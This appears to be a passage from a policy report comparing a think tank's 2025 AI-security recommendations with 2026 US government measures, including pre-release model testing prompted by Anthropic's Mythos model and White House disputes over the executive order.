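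CNAS authors had supported outside evaluation since 2023, and Egan and colleagues wanted both government and private testers in any mandatory system. The agreement is at most a *shared proposal*, because many others had also asked for independent checks and the companies' commitments remain voluntary.

### The 2025 advice beside the 2026 measures

Apart from the NSA's help with security, which comes from the March 2025 submission, the proposals in the table are from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*.

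| CNAS proposal | Government action in 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI leads work on AI risks | Treasury, NSA and CISA lead under the order; Commerce later manages reviews | *Not adopted* in the order; closer in practice |
| $59.2 million a year for CAISI | No money in the order or NSPM-11 | *Not adopted* there |
| A plan for compulsory reporting and tests | Voluntary framework; no public plan | *Not adopted* |
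| A working group led by OSTP and the National Security Council | A task force with a 120-day assignment and different leadership | *Not adopted* as proposed |
| Contingency plans for AI dangers | None in the order or NSPM-11 | *Not adopted* in either text |
| An AI Security Review Board | A definition of incident response, but no board | *Not adopted* |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Nothing in the order or NSPM-11 | *Not adopted* in either text |
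| AI companies join an information-sharing centre for infrastructure | The clearinghouse includes both groups | *Shared proposal* |
| NSA helps companies protect their models | Partnerships under NSPM-11 | *Shared proposal* |
| Outside testers | Outside auditors under the accord | *Shared proposal*, in part |

Egan and colleagues had asked Congress, not the president, to protect whistleblowers. They supported a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced in May 2025 and that was still in committee that November. The absence of whistleblower protections from the order is therefore weak evidence of the administration's view of them.

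The task force comes closer to the proposed working group than the order did, since it brings together the administration's scattered AI work. But Egan and colleagues wanted a standing group that would also meet between crises. Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, planned to start by consulting industries such as energy and finance.

### Mythos, the White House and years of advice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. According to CSIS, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives.

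In early May 2026, the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach. The White House was also considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, suggested approving models the way the government approves medicines.

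The timing is strong evidence that Mythos caused the order. CNAS researchers had been recommending tests before release since July 2023, but Trump's officials left the matter to voluntary agreements until they saw what Mythos could do, then wrote an order within two months. The order's contents point to Mythos too, because they address only the danger it had just demonstrated, while Egan and colleagues had warned of several. Bessent's response to Mythos also explains the Treasury's leading role better than CNAS's advice does, since CNAS had favoured CAISI.

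Disputes inside the White House better explain why the order was so mild. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled at the last minute. Nie wrote that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly persuaded him to withdraw the draft by warning that regulation would slow the race with China. The draft was already voluntary, and the main change in the final version was to cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. A 90-day wait is long for a company whose best model may be out of date within months. CSIS reads the cut as a compromise between officials worried about security and those closer to the industry.

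The two camps still disagreed after the order. Curi lists Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, among those who encouraged some oversight, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among those wary of it. None of the four is known to have cited CNAS in this dispute.

Earlier advice may still have shaped the response. CAISI already existed and had tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic, so officials could extend a familiar practice. CSIS considers the order largely an expansion of that practice to more agencies. CNAS researchers were among the many who argued in 2025 for keeping the institute. This report therefore classifies voluntary testing before release as a *shared proposal*.

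IAPS, another think tank, was more direct, saying that the order advanced several recommendations from its memo *After Mythos*, which, as its title shows, was also a response to the model. None of the five CNAS researchers who commented in June claimed credit.

Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in IST's *Rapid Reaction* (2026) that the United States "should not and cannot be surprised" by such abilities anymore. Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND's part in Biden's order, also changed his emphasis. After Trump signed the new order, Cruz wrote that Congress "must address catastrophic risk" without giving ground to China or restricting free expression (*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*). Mythos is a more likely reason for the change than think-tank advice, which he had distrusted.
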